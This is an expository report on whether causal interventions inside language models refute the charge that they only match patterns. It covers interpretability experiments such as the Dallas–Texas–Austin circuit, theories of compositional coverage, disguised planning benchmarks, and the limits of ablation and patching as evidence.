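# Causal internal states and the charge that language models only match patterns

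## The argument from causal internal states and what it is meant to refute

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and can converse on almost any subject, write software and pass professional examinations. People disagree about what explains these abilities. One view, which this report calls the dismissal, is that a model produces its outputs only by matching statistical patterns in its training text.

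Opponents of the charge that language models only match patterns have lately turned to evidence from inside the models. Researchers can find an internal state that seems to stand for something (Texas, say, or the plural), change it while the model is running, and see the output change accordingly. These opponents argue that a model that works through such states is doing more than matching patterns. The conclusion of this causal-state argument is that the charge is false of any output that a model produces through internal states that carry information and causally shape that output.

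### How a model picks the next word

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the earlier tokens. After "To be or not to", it might give the highest probability to "be". The program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating these steps to produce long answers.

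A language model turns text into probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, which at first depends only on that token, so "bank" gets the same vector beside a river as on a high street. Each layer then adds to the vector. In the transformer, the dominant design, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, so "mud" and "fish" earlier in the sentence can shift "bank" towards its riverside sense. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one token's vector at a time. It combines the information attention has brought in and adds associated information that the model learned in training. The vector from the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

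Developers train a language model by having it predict each next token in enormous amounts of text, while an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections in the network) to improve the predictions. Further training turns the model into a usable chatbot, after which the weights stay fixed. Activations, by contrast, are the numbers the network computes between input and output for one particular text. In this debate, an internal state is an activation or a pattern of activations.

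### Reading internal states and changing them

Researchers often test what information an internal state carries by training a probe, a small classifier whose only input is the model's activations. To test whether a model keeps track of singular and plural subjects, for example, they run it on sentences labelled as having one or the other, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the labels. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about number. The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this evidence merely correlational. The activations could carry the information without the model ever using it.

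So researchers keep the input the same, change an internal state during processing, and see what happens to the output. Ablation deletes a state. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Patching copies in a state from another run. For example, one could save the state that carries number from a run on "I ate this" and paste it into a run on "I ate these". Goldstein and Levinstein use almost the same example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. A model should favour "apples" after "I ate these", and if it uses the number state, changing that state from plural to singular should make "apple" more likely.

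Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in the space of a model's possible activations, and researchers can steer the model by adding one of these directions to its activations. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that when Anthropic's researchers strengthened it, the model answered a question about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's by naming the bridge.

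### Texas, swapped for California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the ending of a very similar sentence in its training data.

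To tell these apart, the researchers needed units that a human can understand. Most single neurons are involved in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP neurons, made up of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few texts and often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a word, a place or a topic. They then traced which features influenced which others on the Dallas prompt. "Dallas" features strengthened "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" strengthened a group that pushes the model to name a capital. The "Texas" features and this group together strengthened "Austin".

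This map describes the substitute, which copies the real model imperfectly, so the team treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other states' capitals, while the say-a-capital features hardly changed. When they suppressed the say-a-capital features, the model finished the sentence with something that was not a capital. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they turned the Texas features down and the California features up, and the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. Similar swaps needed a stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state.

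Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, alongside the path through Texas. This complicates the argument, because the model seems to have a plain association between the two cities as well as the two-step route, and both favour the same answer. Someone who thinks models only match patterns would expect roughly this, since the two names must appear together in a great deal of text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* presents a test of two-step questions designed to avoid this kind of shortcut. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer "United States" only because her name appeared near those words in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared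 together in training, and the Dallas prompt would be unlikely to pass that filter.

The direct link from Dallas to Austin bypasses Texas, yet the answer still changed to Sacramento. The route through Texas must therefore contribute substantially to the answer, at least at the intervention strength the researchers used. Other models have this ability too. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that newer models chain two and even three facts without writing out any steps, and that they do better on two-fact questions when the prompt repeats the problem or contains filler tokens.

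It is harder to say how much of a model's behaviour works like this. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their cases from these successes and present them as existence proofs.

### The dismissal and its defenders

The dismissal predates these experiments. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning, because nothing in its training connects words to the world. They illustrated this with a very clever octopus that listens in on two people talking through an undersea cable between their islands. The octopus has never seen a tree, but it learns the patterns of talk about trees well enough to imitate one of the islanders convincingly. Then someone invents a catapult and describes it. The octopus has no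 pattern to go on, and on Bender and Koller's view it cannot understand what a catapult is or predict how it works.

A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, though much of the paper is about other matters, such as the environmental harm and financial cost of ever larger models and the biases in text from the internet. They describe a language model as stitching together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning.

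Some critics still attribute language models' abilities to memorisation and shallow pattern matching. Millière and Buckner name Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and Karthik Valmeekam, writing in 2025, among them. Such sceptics can point to the models' brittleness, because performance can collapse when someone slightly rewords a problem that a model has solved.

Beckmann and Queloz spell out and oppose the crudest version of the charge that language models only match patterns, which holds that a modern model does what older n-gram programs did, on a vastly larger scale. Those programs counted how often each short run of words occurred in a body of text and used the counts to predict the next word. After "The best pet is a", for example, such a program would use the counts to choose between "dog" and "cat". A critic need not hold so simple a view, since "pattern matching" covers several quite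 different processes.

The fact that training rewards a language model for predicting the next token does not show that predicting tokens is all the model does. Millière and Buckner call this popular inference the redescription fallacy. They point out that chatbots go through later training with other aims, and that the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. A model might predict text about Texas by keeping track of Texas. The charge that models only match patterns could still be true even though this argument for it fails, and showing that it is false requires evidence about how trained models actually produce their outputs.

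### The argument in steps

Written out, the causal-state argument runs as follows:

1. According to the dismissal, a model's outputs do not come from operations on internal states that stand for what the text is about.
2. Interventions reveal that some outputs do come from operations on such states.
3. A process that operates on such states is not pattern matching.
4. So the dismissal is false of those outputs.

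The Dallas case fits this argument well because the word "Texas" appears nowhere in the prompt. The state that seems to stand for Texas therefore arose in the model's own processing, and replacing it changed the answer in the way its apparent content would suggest. The case doesn't show how the model produces outputs that nobody has examined. But the dismissal claims that models do "nothing more than" match patterns, so one clear exception is enough to refute it in its general form, even if the method used to find that exception fails on most prompts.

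The premises are not equally secure. Experiments bear only on premise 2, which assumes that the intervention altered the right state and that the state represents something. Premise 1 is about what critics mean, and a critic may object that nobody ever denied that models have internal states. The argument then depends entirely on premise 3, which no experiment can establish because it concerns what counts as pattern matching.

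Philosophers who argue along these lines draw conclusions of different strength. Yetman (2025) draws the most modest one in *Representation in large language models*, arguing that representations drive part of what models do and that memorisation and "stochastic table look-up" do not account for all of it. Machine learning researchers apply the word "representation" to nearly anything between input and output, but Yetman counts a state as a representation only if the system can exploit the information it carries. Yetman takes no position on whether models represent the wider world or only features of text, or on whether they have beliefs, concepts or understanding.

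Goldstein and Levinstein go further and argue that models have robust internal representations of the world. They base this on checking models against several existing theories of representation. They reply to the stochastic-parrot charge that a model could come to represent the world as a means of predicting the next word, and that the internal structure researchers have found does not fit the charge. They also think the charge would threaten human cognition as well. They reach no firm verdict on the octopus, but suggest that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about whatever lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, because that would require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive.

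Beckmann and Queloz are willing to speak of understanding in models, and they divide it into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding when it links the many ways of referring to a thing to a single feature. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects features into facts, and principled understanding when it finds a rule behind many facts and no longer has to store them one by one. But models often run several mechanisms side by side for the same task, as with the two routes to Austin, and Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such understanding is radically different from the human kind.

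The modest version is the easiest to defend, but it refutes the least. If the only alternative is look-up in a stored table, then showing that a model does something else settles the question. A critic who means something subtler by pattern matching can agree with Yetman and still say that language models only match patterns.

### Two retrievals in a row

A critic who says language models only match patterns can accept every measurement in the Dallas experiment. Suppose the model learned in training to associate Dallas with Texas, and Texas together with "capital" with Austin. Given the prompt, it retrieved the first association and then the second. Each step matches something present to something stored, and on this view two such steps in a row are still pattern matching.

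The other side's descriptions partly support the critic. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the result as the composing of "separately stored facts". Beckmann and Queloz explain how a model recalls a fact with a simplified case, in which a single learned weight connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature, so that activity in the first produces activity in the second. They consider this link more than a likely string of words because it joins features that represent things. The critic sees a cue paired with a stored item, and interprets the swap the same way. When California replaces Texas, the second retrieval starts from a different cue and returns a different capital.

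## What "pattern matching" can mean

Whether two retrievals in a row still count as pattern matching depends on what the phrase means. Critics of language models use it for at least four processes: looking up a stored answer, predicting the next word from counts of short word sequences, retrieving the stored material that most resembles the input, and swapping one fragment of the input for another that has been used the same way before. Each process fails on different unfamiliar inputs, so experiments can help distinguish them. They also bear differently on premise 3 of the causal-state argument, which holds that a process operating on internal states that stand for things is not pattern matching.

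### Exact look-up

A look-up table is a stored list of inputs with their outputs. A system that uses one finds the input in the list and returns the output beside it, without computing it. Yetman's example is a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12. A system that can only retrieve answers from this table can answer 12 × 12 but not 13 × 12. If language models were look-up tables, they would fail on every input missing from the table, however similar it was to a stored one.

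The idea isn't absurd, since a big enough table can reproduce any finite function. The philosopher Ned Block once imagined a machine that holds whole conversations using such a table. Yetman finds traces of the idea in several critics. Bender and Koller wrote that a language model would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response to keep answering coherently. The famous sentence in the stochastic parrots paper about stitching together sequences of words is ambiguous. It may only describe the model's task, which is to combine words the way the training text does, or it may claim that the model does this by drawing outputs at random from a learned table. Only the second reading conflicts with the view that models use representations.

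Exact look-up is false as a general account of language models. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorize some passages word for word, but also write text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that their capacity to memorize is limited. Yetman cites an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples pairing colour names with RGB codes (three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue), all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three guesses 34% of the time. The researchers then reassigned the codes systematically, so that every pairing was new but the colours kept their distances and directions from one another. Memorized pairings would not have helped, yet the model scored 36%. When the researchers shuffled the pairings at random, it scored 13%.

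This doesn't mean that models never look things up. Yetman accepts that they sometimes do, as people do when they recite something by rote.

### Counts of short runs of words

When an n-gram program meets a run of words it has never counted, it can fall back on a shorter run, so unlike a look-up table it nearly always has an answer. But it can't use anything outside its window of a few words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a program that uses only the last two words will probably favour "is" instead of "are", because "the cabinet is" is a common phrase. Modern language models tend to get such sentences right. Millière and Buckner cite work in which models were trained only on sentences with the subject right next to its verb. The models still made the two agree when many words came between them, which they could not have learned from counts of short runs.

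The comparison with n-gram models fails even with a longer window. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) calls language models "n-gram models on steroids" and describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as roughly a 3,001-gram model because it predicts each token from about 3,000 earlier ones. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 3,000-token contexts has more than 14,000 digits. Almost every context that long is new, so the model can't predict the next token by counting what followed the same context before. It must be relating the new context to old ones in some other way.

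Simple counts can still describe much of what a model does. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) compares a small model of 160 million parameters with n-gram rules drawn from its training data. Some of the rules ignore part of the context, which helps with texts whose exact wording never occurred in training. For each prediction, the method picks the rule whose statistics are closest to the model's own, and the rule and the model often agree on the most likely next token. The paper rightly calls these rules descriptions and not explanations, because the method chooses each rule after seeing the prediction, which is much easier than knowing in advance which rule will fit.

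### Retrieval by resemblance

Kambhampati has a more plausible account of how models cope with new contexts, which he calls "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone put into it, a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word, mixing material from many sources. This would explain why models can write something new, why they make things up, and why they often can't recite a text exactly. Kambhampati compares their success on reasoning problems to a job candidate's success in explaining why manhole covers are round. A good answer may once have shown how well someone could think, but now it mostly shows that they have studied lists of interview questions.

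On this account, a model should do well on problems similar to something it has stored, and worse as the similarity decreases. Millière and Buckner describe a closely related position in statistical terms, that models interpolate between memorized examples and so are reliable where the training data provides good coverage and unreliable elsewhere.

People who see language models as retrieval systems need not look down on them. In the talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) described generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis that works by formula, but added that much of human culture is formulaic too, "and that is OK".

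The computer scientist Walid Saba has compared language models to fuzzy hash tables. An ordinary hash table uses a formula to turn each input into the address where its answer is stored, while a fuzzy one sends inputs with shared features to the same address, or "bucket". Yetman illustrates this with a machine that translates English into French. An exact translator that has stored "cat" with "chat" and "kitten" with "chaton" cannot translate "kitty". An approximate translator might sort words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. Its bucket for "chat" contains "ca" and "at", and its bucket for "chaton" contains "ki", "it", "tt", "te" and "en". "Kitty" shares three pairs with the "chaton" bucket and none with the other, so the machine correctly returns "chaton" even though "kitty" was never stored.

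Yetman replies that this process itself involves representation. The buckets are plausibly learned representations of features of the input, and the system works by comparing new words with them. He responds similarly to Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, arguing that compressing text is one way for a model to form representations.

The reply works against anyone who thinks approximate retrieval shows that models have no representations. But it also weakens the causal-state argument. The translator is a clear case of pattern matching, so if it also has representations, then representing and matching are compatible and premise 3 is false as a general rule. Someone who wants to conclude that models do more than match patterns can't accept this, but Yetman can, having argued only that representations drive part of what models do.

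What the buckets represent also matters. "Kitchen" shares as many letter pairs with the "chaton" bucket as "kitty" does, so the machine would translate "kitchen" as if it were "kitten". The buckets group words by spelling rather than meaning. A critic who says that models only match surface patterns can accept that a model has representations like these and still hold that view. A system that grouped "kitty" with "kitten" and left out "kitchen" would be harder to dismiss.

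### Planning problems in disguise

To test whether GPT-4 was retrieving or planning, Kambhampati's group gave it problems such as Blocks World, in which the task is to find a series of moves that restacks blocks into a given arrangement. GPT-4 solved about 30% of these. The researchers then disguised the names of the actions and objects, which doesn't change the logic of a problem or affect conventional planning software. GPT-4's performance collapsed, as would be expected of a system that retrieves answers by the similarity of words.

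Newer models have done far better on the same kind of test. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Some of the problems had hundreds of blocks. They also made a second version of each problem, with random strings in place of all the names. A separate program checked every plan. The table gives the number of problems each system solved.

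| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Results are similar on PlanBench, a collection of planning problems from Kambhampati's own group. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help, solved about 97% of the problems in four sets, one of which was a disguised Blocks World. GPT-5.4 did much worse without help than with it, so even recent models differ a lot.

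Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it regularly recognized the disguised puzzles in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. For example, it recognized the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from its structure, although every name had changed. But the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by only seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. If the model had relied mainly on remembering familiar puzzles, the disguise should have hurt it much more where it failed to recognize them.

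Names still mattered, since every language model in the table did worse without them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised problems. A critic can also say that each step of this reasoning is a retrieval triggered by the problem's structure rather than its wording. That may be true, but then almost any success could count as retrieval. We can't derive a definite prediction from this account until someone specifies which resemblances a model can use.

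### Swapping fragments that behave alike

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, offer a definition precise enough to test. Suppose a learner sees inputs of three numbers, each with a single number as its output, and the training data contains these examples:

- 1, 2, 5 → 7
- 3, 4, 5 → 7
- 1, 2, 6 → 9

The fragments "1, 2" and "3, 4" gave the same output when followed by 5, the only context they share. A learner that treats them as interchangeable can handle the unseen sequence 3, 4, 6. It replaces "3, 4" with "1, 2" and predicts 9, the output for 1, 2, 6.

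Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if the training data contains both in at least k shared contexts and the outputs agree in every shared context. In the example, k is 1. Adding 1, 2, 8 → 4 and 3, 4, 8 → 4 to the data would raise k to 2. If those two outputs differed, the fragments would not be equivalent for any k, even though the outputs agree when 5 follows the fragments.

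These equivalences define a substitution graph, in which each possible input is a node and an edge connects two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The coverage of the training data is the set of inputs that can be reached from a training example through one or more swaps. It is called k-coverage when fragments must share k contexts to count as equivalent. Under this definition, pattern matching is generalization by such swaps, so it cannot extend to inputs outside the coverage.

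In the original three-line example, 3, 4, 6 lies inside coverage. The input 3, 4, 8 lies outside, because the only available swap leads to 1, 2, 8, which the learner hasn't seen. The input 2, 1, 5 is also outside, because the training data contains no example of how "2, 1" behaves. If the order of the first two numbers never mattered, someone who knew this would still answer 7.

Coverage depends only on the training data, and for tasks of fixed length an algorithm can compute it without examining any model. The definition therefore limits what a pattern matcher can get right but not how it works inside, so a matcher may or may not have internal states that stand for things.

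### Tasks built from random tables

To study matching alone, Chang and colleagues needed tasks that offered no other way to generalize. Their main task has two steps:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The function f₁ turns the first two tokens into an intermediate value, b, and f₂ combines b with the third token to give the answer, t. The learner sees the three tokens and t, but not b. In the basic version there were 50 possible tokens, and both functions were random tables, so there was no arithmetic or other regularity to discover. The researchers set aside 30% of the entries in each table and built the training examples from the rest. They trained models from scratch using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The standard model had 96 million parameters.

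Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training continued. Each of these test questions needed at least one table entry that the model had not encountered in training, and because the tables were random, no learner could have inferred it. The result confirms that the task isolates pattern matching, but it is not evidence that language models in general are limited to pattern matching.

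The results inside coverage are more informative. With 5,000 training examples, every test question that combined familiar steps in a new way was covered at k = 1, so a learner that needed just one shared context could have answered them all. The real models needed more shared contexts than that. When trained on 10,000 examples, they learned questions with many shared contexts sooner and more reliably than questions with few, which still lagged after long training. One shared context is weak evidence that two fragments lead to the same intermediate value, because with 50 possible outputs, fragments that lead to different values will still agree in a given context about one time in 50 by chance.

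How much data would be enough to answer every such question? Chang and colleagues prove that for a learner that stays within k-coverage, the required number of examples grows with the number of tokens, n, as n raised to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k, if one ignores logarithmic factors. A rough calculation gives the same exponent:

- There are about n³ possible inputs, so N training examples include a fraction p = N/n³ of them.
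- About n different pairs (x₁, x₂) lead to any given intermediate value. Two of these pairs both appear before a particular x₃ with probability p², and there are n choices of x₃, so the two pairs share np² contexts on average.
- When np² is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)ᵏ.
- Every pair needs at least one such partner among the n or so others, so n(np²)ᵏ must be at least about 1. Putting N/n³ in place of p and solving for N gives the exponent 2.5 − 0.5/k.

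The exponent is 2 when k is 1 and 2.25 when k is 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. The measured value was 2.26. At that rate, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the training data the model needs by nearly five and the number of possible inputs by eight. The fit is good, but the theory doesn't specify how many shared contexts a neural network needs, so any value from 2 up to 2.5 would have been consistent with it.

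Larger models were no better at this. The exponent was 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for the standard one and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. Mamba, which is not a transformer, also had an exponent within the predicted range. The exponent varied more on a related task with two first steps side by side, falling from 2.47 in the smallest model to 2.17 in the largest. But on the basic task, the amount of data needed seems to depend on the task itself and hardly at all on model size.

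### The intermediate value inside the matcher

Chang and colleagues also looked at the activations of these models. When different pairs of first tokens led to the same intermediate value, the model's states at the second token clustered tightly. To measure this, they took the average similarity between states with the same intermediate value and subtracted the average similarity between states with different ones. The more shared contexts a fragment had in the training data, the tighter the clustering. States for inputs outside coverage did not cluster.

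They then used patching to test whether the clusters affect the output. They took a run whose first two tokens led to a different intermediate value, copied its state at a single layer and position into the original run, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the answer from the other run. A score of 0 meant the copied state had no effect, and a score of 1 meant it had as much effect as changing the input itself. The effect was strong in the early layers at the second token, where the clusters were. The same held with up to 200 tokens and on tasks with three steps.

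This is a counterexample to premise 3. The models generalize by pattern matching, in a precise sense of the term, on tasks designed to allow nothing else. They do so through internal states that carry information about an intermediate value and help cause the answer, even though the training examples never label that value. Swapping such a state would change the output accordingly, but that would not rule out pattern matching. The state for Texas in the Dallas example could have arisen the same way, since Dallas and Houston are interchangeable in questions about state capitals.

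A good answer in the argument's defense is that the word "representation" was meant for just this kind of state, one that groups many different inputs under a single value and that later processing uses for that value. On this view, the experiment shows how a network can come to represent something by learning from patterns. Nobody told these models that there was an intermediate value, and they formed a state for it because that helped them predict. So even a model that does match patterns can contain more than stored sequences of tokens.

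This answer defends the claim that models have representations, but it gives up premise 3, which leaves a narrower argument. Interventions can refute the charge that models only match patterns if it means that models have no internal states that stand for things. But if the charge means that models cannot generalize beyond the swaps their training data supports, no intervention on an internal state that stands for Texas will settle it. Refuting that version requires showing that models succeed on inputs outside the training data's coverage.

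### When one variable acts by two paths

Chang and colleagues make this kind of matching much harder with a small change to the task. The second token now affects the answer twice, through the intermediate value as before and directly as an input to the second step. Even if "1, 2" and "3, 4" lead to the same intermediate value, they are no longer interchangeable, because the second step also receives the 2 or the 4. Swaps are now safe only between pairs that also share a second token, so the same amount of data covers far fewer inputs.

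The standard model failed to master this task even with 50,000 training examples, out of about 61,000 possible combinations of familiar steps. The model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better, and Mamba failed in a similar way. With extremely long training, the standard model eventually reached 96%, but it never formed a single state for each intermediate value. Its states clustered by the combination of intermediate value and second token.

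So a model can answer almost every question correctly without having the internal state an observer would expect from the task's structure. An observer can also overlook a state that the model does have. Chang and colleagues found that even on the simpler task, the clusters did not necessarily line up with the vectors the model uses for its vocabulary. As a result, the logit lens, a popular method that reads an intermediate state as though it were the model's final one, could miss them.

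Writing out the steps helps only partly. Training models to state the intermediate values before answering lowered the exponent for a three-step task from 2.58 to 1.76. On the task with two paths, the models improved but still fell short of the perfect score they reached on the simpler task, and their states still depended partly on the second token.

Chang and colleagues suggest that this problem may help explain why planning is hard for language models, since a plan must track things that affect later steps in several ways. The strongest models now plan much better than you would expect from that explanation, at least when they can reason at length in writing, so they may have learned some other way to generalize.

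### Generalizing beyond coverage

Chang and colleagues list two mechanisms that could take a model further than pattern matching, and they regard the list as preliminary.

One mechanism uses a general property of a function. A model that has learned that the order of two inputs never matters can infer the answer for 2, 1, 5 from the answer for 1, 2, 5, even with no evidence about the fragment "2, 1". Learning that some input is always irrelevant would help in the same way. Pattern matching can't do this because each equivalence it learns is content-specific, meaning that it holds only for particular fragments. That would explain a well-known failure in which models trained on "B is a parent of A" do not infer that A is a child of B. Nothing in such training data shows that the two statements are equivalent. Negation raises the same difficulty, since the rule that "not p" is false whenever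 p is true has to hold for statements the model has never seen.

The other mechanism reuses one operation in several places. In the random tasks, the two steps had separate tables, so learning one didn't help with the other. The steps of real tasks often have more in common. If both steps used the same table, a model that had learned an entry in the first step could apply it in the second, even if that entry had never come up there. Recurrent networks build in this kind of reuse by applying the same weights at every step of a sequence.

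Nobody knows how much of what chatbots do falls within coverage. The definition applies to fixed-length sequences with a single output token, and Chang and colleagues leave its extension to natural text for future work. The disguised planning problems are the nearest thing to a test. The random names in those problems were new, so the models had to learn each name's role from the prompt. If matching means swapping particular fragments that behaved alike in training, it is hard to see how it could produce 231 correct plans out of 360. A model could produce them by treating each name as a placeholder for whatever the problem assigns to it. Computer scientists call this variable binding, and Chang and colleagues give it as an example of a mechanism that is not pattern matching.

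## What changing an internal state can prove

Chang and colleagues trained small models on random tables. These models could generalize only by matching patterns, yet copying in a state from another run changed their answers accordingly. So a successful intervention alone can't show that a system does more than match patterns. It may still establish a weaker claim, such as that a state contributes to an answer or that a network follows a particular series of steps. These claims need different amounts of evidence.

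### Signs and causes

Interventions matter because of the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and would do so only through X. For example, a falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm. Air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, so they change together even though neither causes the other.

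A probe may successfully read information from a model's activations that the model never uses. Yetman points out that a large probe might even compute things from the activations that the model's later layers could not, which is why researchers usually keep probes small and simple.

A probe can also pick up the wrong property. Yetman describes how Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes were between 72% and 97% accurate, but on negated versions of the same statements their accuracy fell sharply, sometimes below chance. They had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

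### Causal influence is cheap

An intervention can show that a state has an effect, but nearly every number in a neural network has some effect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that, in a sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because we have its weights and can calculate the effect of any change.

The causal-state argument requires that changing an internal state change the output in the way the state's content predicts. A machine that only looks things up can meet this requirement too. Suppose it stores the multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12. When someone enters a problem, the machine copies the first factor into a register, a small slot of memory. It then goes to the row whose number is in the register, finds the column for the second factor, and prints the entry there. Given 7 × 8, it prints 56. If an experimenter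 changes the register from 7 to 9 after the machine has read the problem, it prints 72.

By the standards of experiments on language models, this is an excellent result. The register records the first factor exactly, so a probe would never be wrong about it. The table covers 144 problems, and in each of them the register could hold 11 other numbers, which makes 1,584 possible changes. Every change produces the right answer for the new number. Yet the machine never multiplies. It only looks up answers in the table, which has no row for 13 if the experimenter sets the register to that number.

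The register only copies part of the input, whereas the word "Texas" appears nowhere in the Dallas prompt. This difference is easy to remove by extending the machine to accept "the number of days in a week, times 8" and look up the 7 in another table first. The register then holds a number that isn't in the input, and the machine still only looks things up.

The swap shows that the machine handles the two factors separately. This rules out the possibility that it merely stores 144 whole problems, each with its answer, because it would then have no separate state for the first factor that someone could change without changing the second. The machine could still be looking up the answer by row and column.

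The word "representation" makes this easy to miss. In a 2017 passage that Yetman quotes, the philosopher William Ramsey complained that the word was being used for essentially any causal intermediary between a network's input and its output. He warned that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he considered vacuous. If the word is used that broadly, showing that a model has representations only shows that something inside it affects its output, which nobody denies. Philosophers have proposed stricter conditions, and the register is a good test case for them.

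### Backup routes

Interventions can also miss real causes. In Yetman's example, a house burns down because a grease fire starts at the same moment that lightning strikes. Either would have been enough, so preventing just one would not have saved the house. An investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

Neural networks contain a lot of redundancy of this kind, partly because some training methods encourage it. Dropout, for instance, switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from relying too heavily on any of them. Other components may also make up for one that a researcher deletes. Claude had a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside its route through Texas. If deleting the Texas state had left the answer at "Austin", the route through Texas might still have contributed to that answer in the normal run.

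Researchers can address this by removing the candidate components one at a time and then together. Yetman notes that this is much easier with a language model than with a house, because researchers can run the same model on the same input as often as they like. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred candidate components make 4,950 pairs, and a network may have three or more routes to the same answer. If deleting a state has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

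### States the network never enters

Positive results can also mislead, because the altered network may be doing something it never does otherwise. Grant, Han and colleagues point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that researchers usually assume the states they create are realistic for the network, and often don't check. They mention that some of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments multiplied the strength of a feature by as much as 15.

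Even a swap between two ordinary states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a state consists of two numbers and, in normal use, always falls within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the edge of this circle. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also tested three popular methods of intervention, and all three produced states that differed from the natural ones.

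An unusual internal state is often harmless, because later layers may not respond to what is unusual about it. It becomes a problem when it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal use and happens to produce the answer the researcher hoped for. Whether this matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to steer a model can use any pathway that works, but someone who wants to know how the model normally finds a state's capital needs to study the pathway it normally uses.

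Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways like this in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions could activate them. The researchers then disabled the pathways to identify exactly which interventions depended on them.

Another method tested was distributed alignment search (DAS), in which a computer learns which part of a state to replace to get the output the researchers want. DAS was very good at finding the planted pathways. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", planted pathways that pushed single neurons outside their normal range supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100% of the successful interventions. The successes on this task that depended on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to normal states than the genuine ones did, so discarding interventions that move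 the state too far from normal could remove more genuine successes than false ones.

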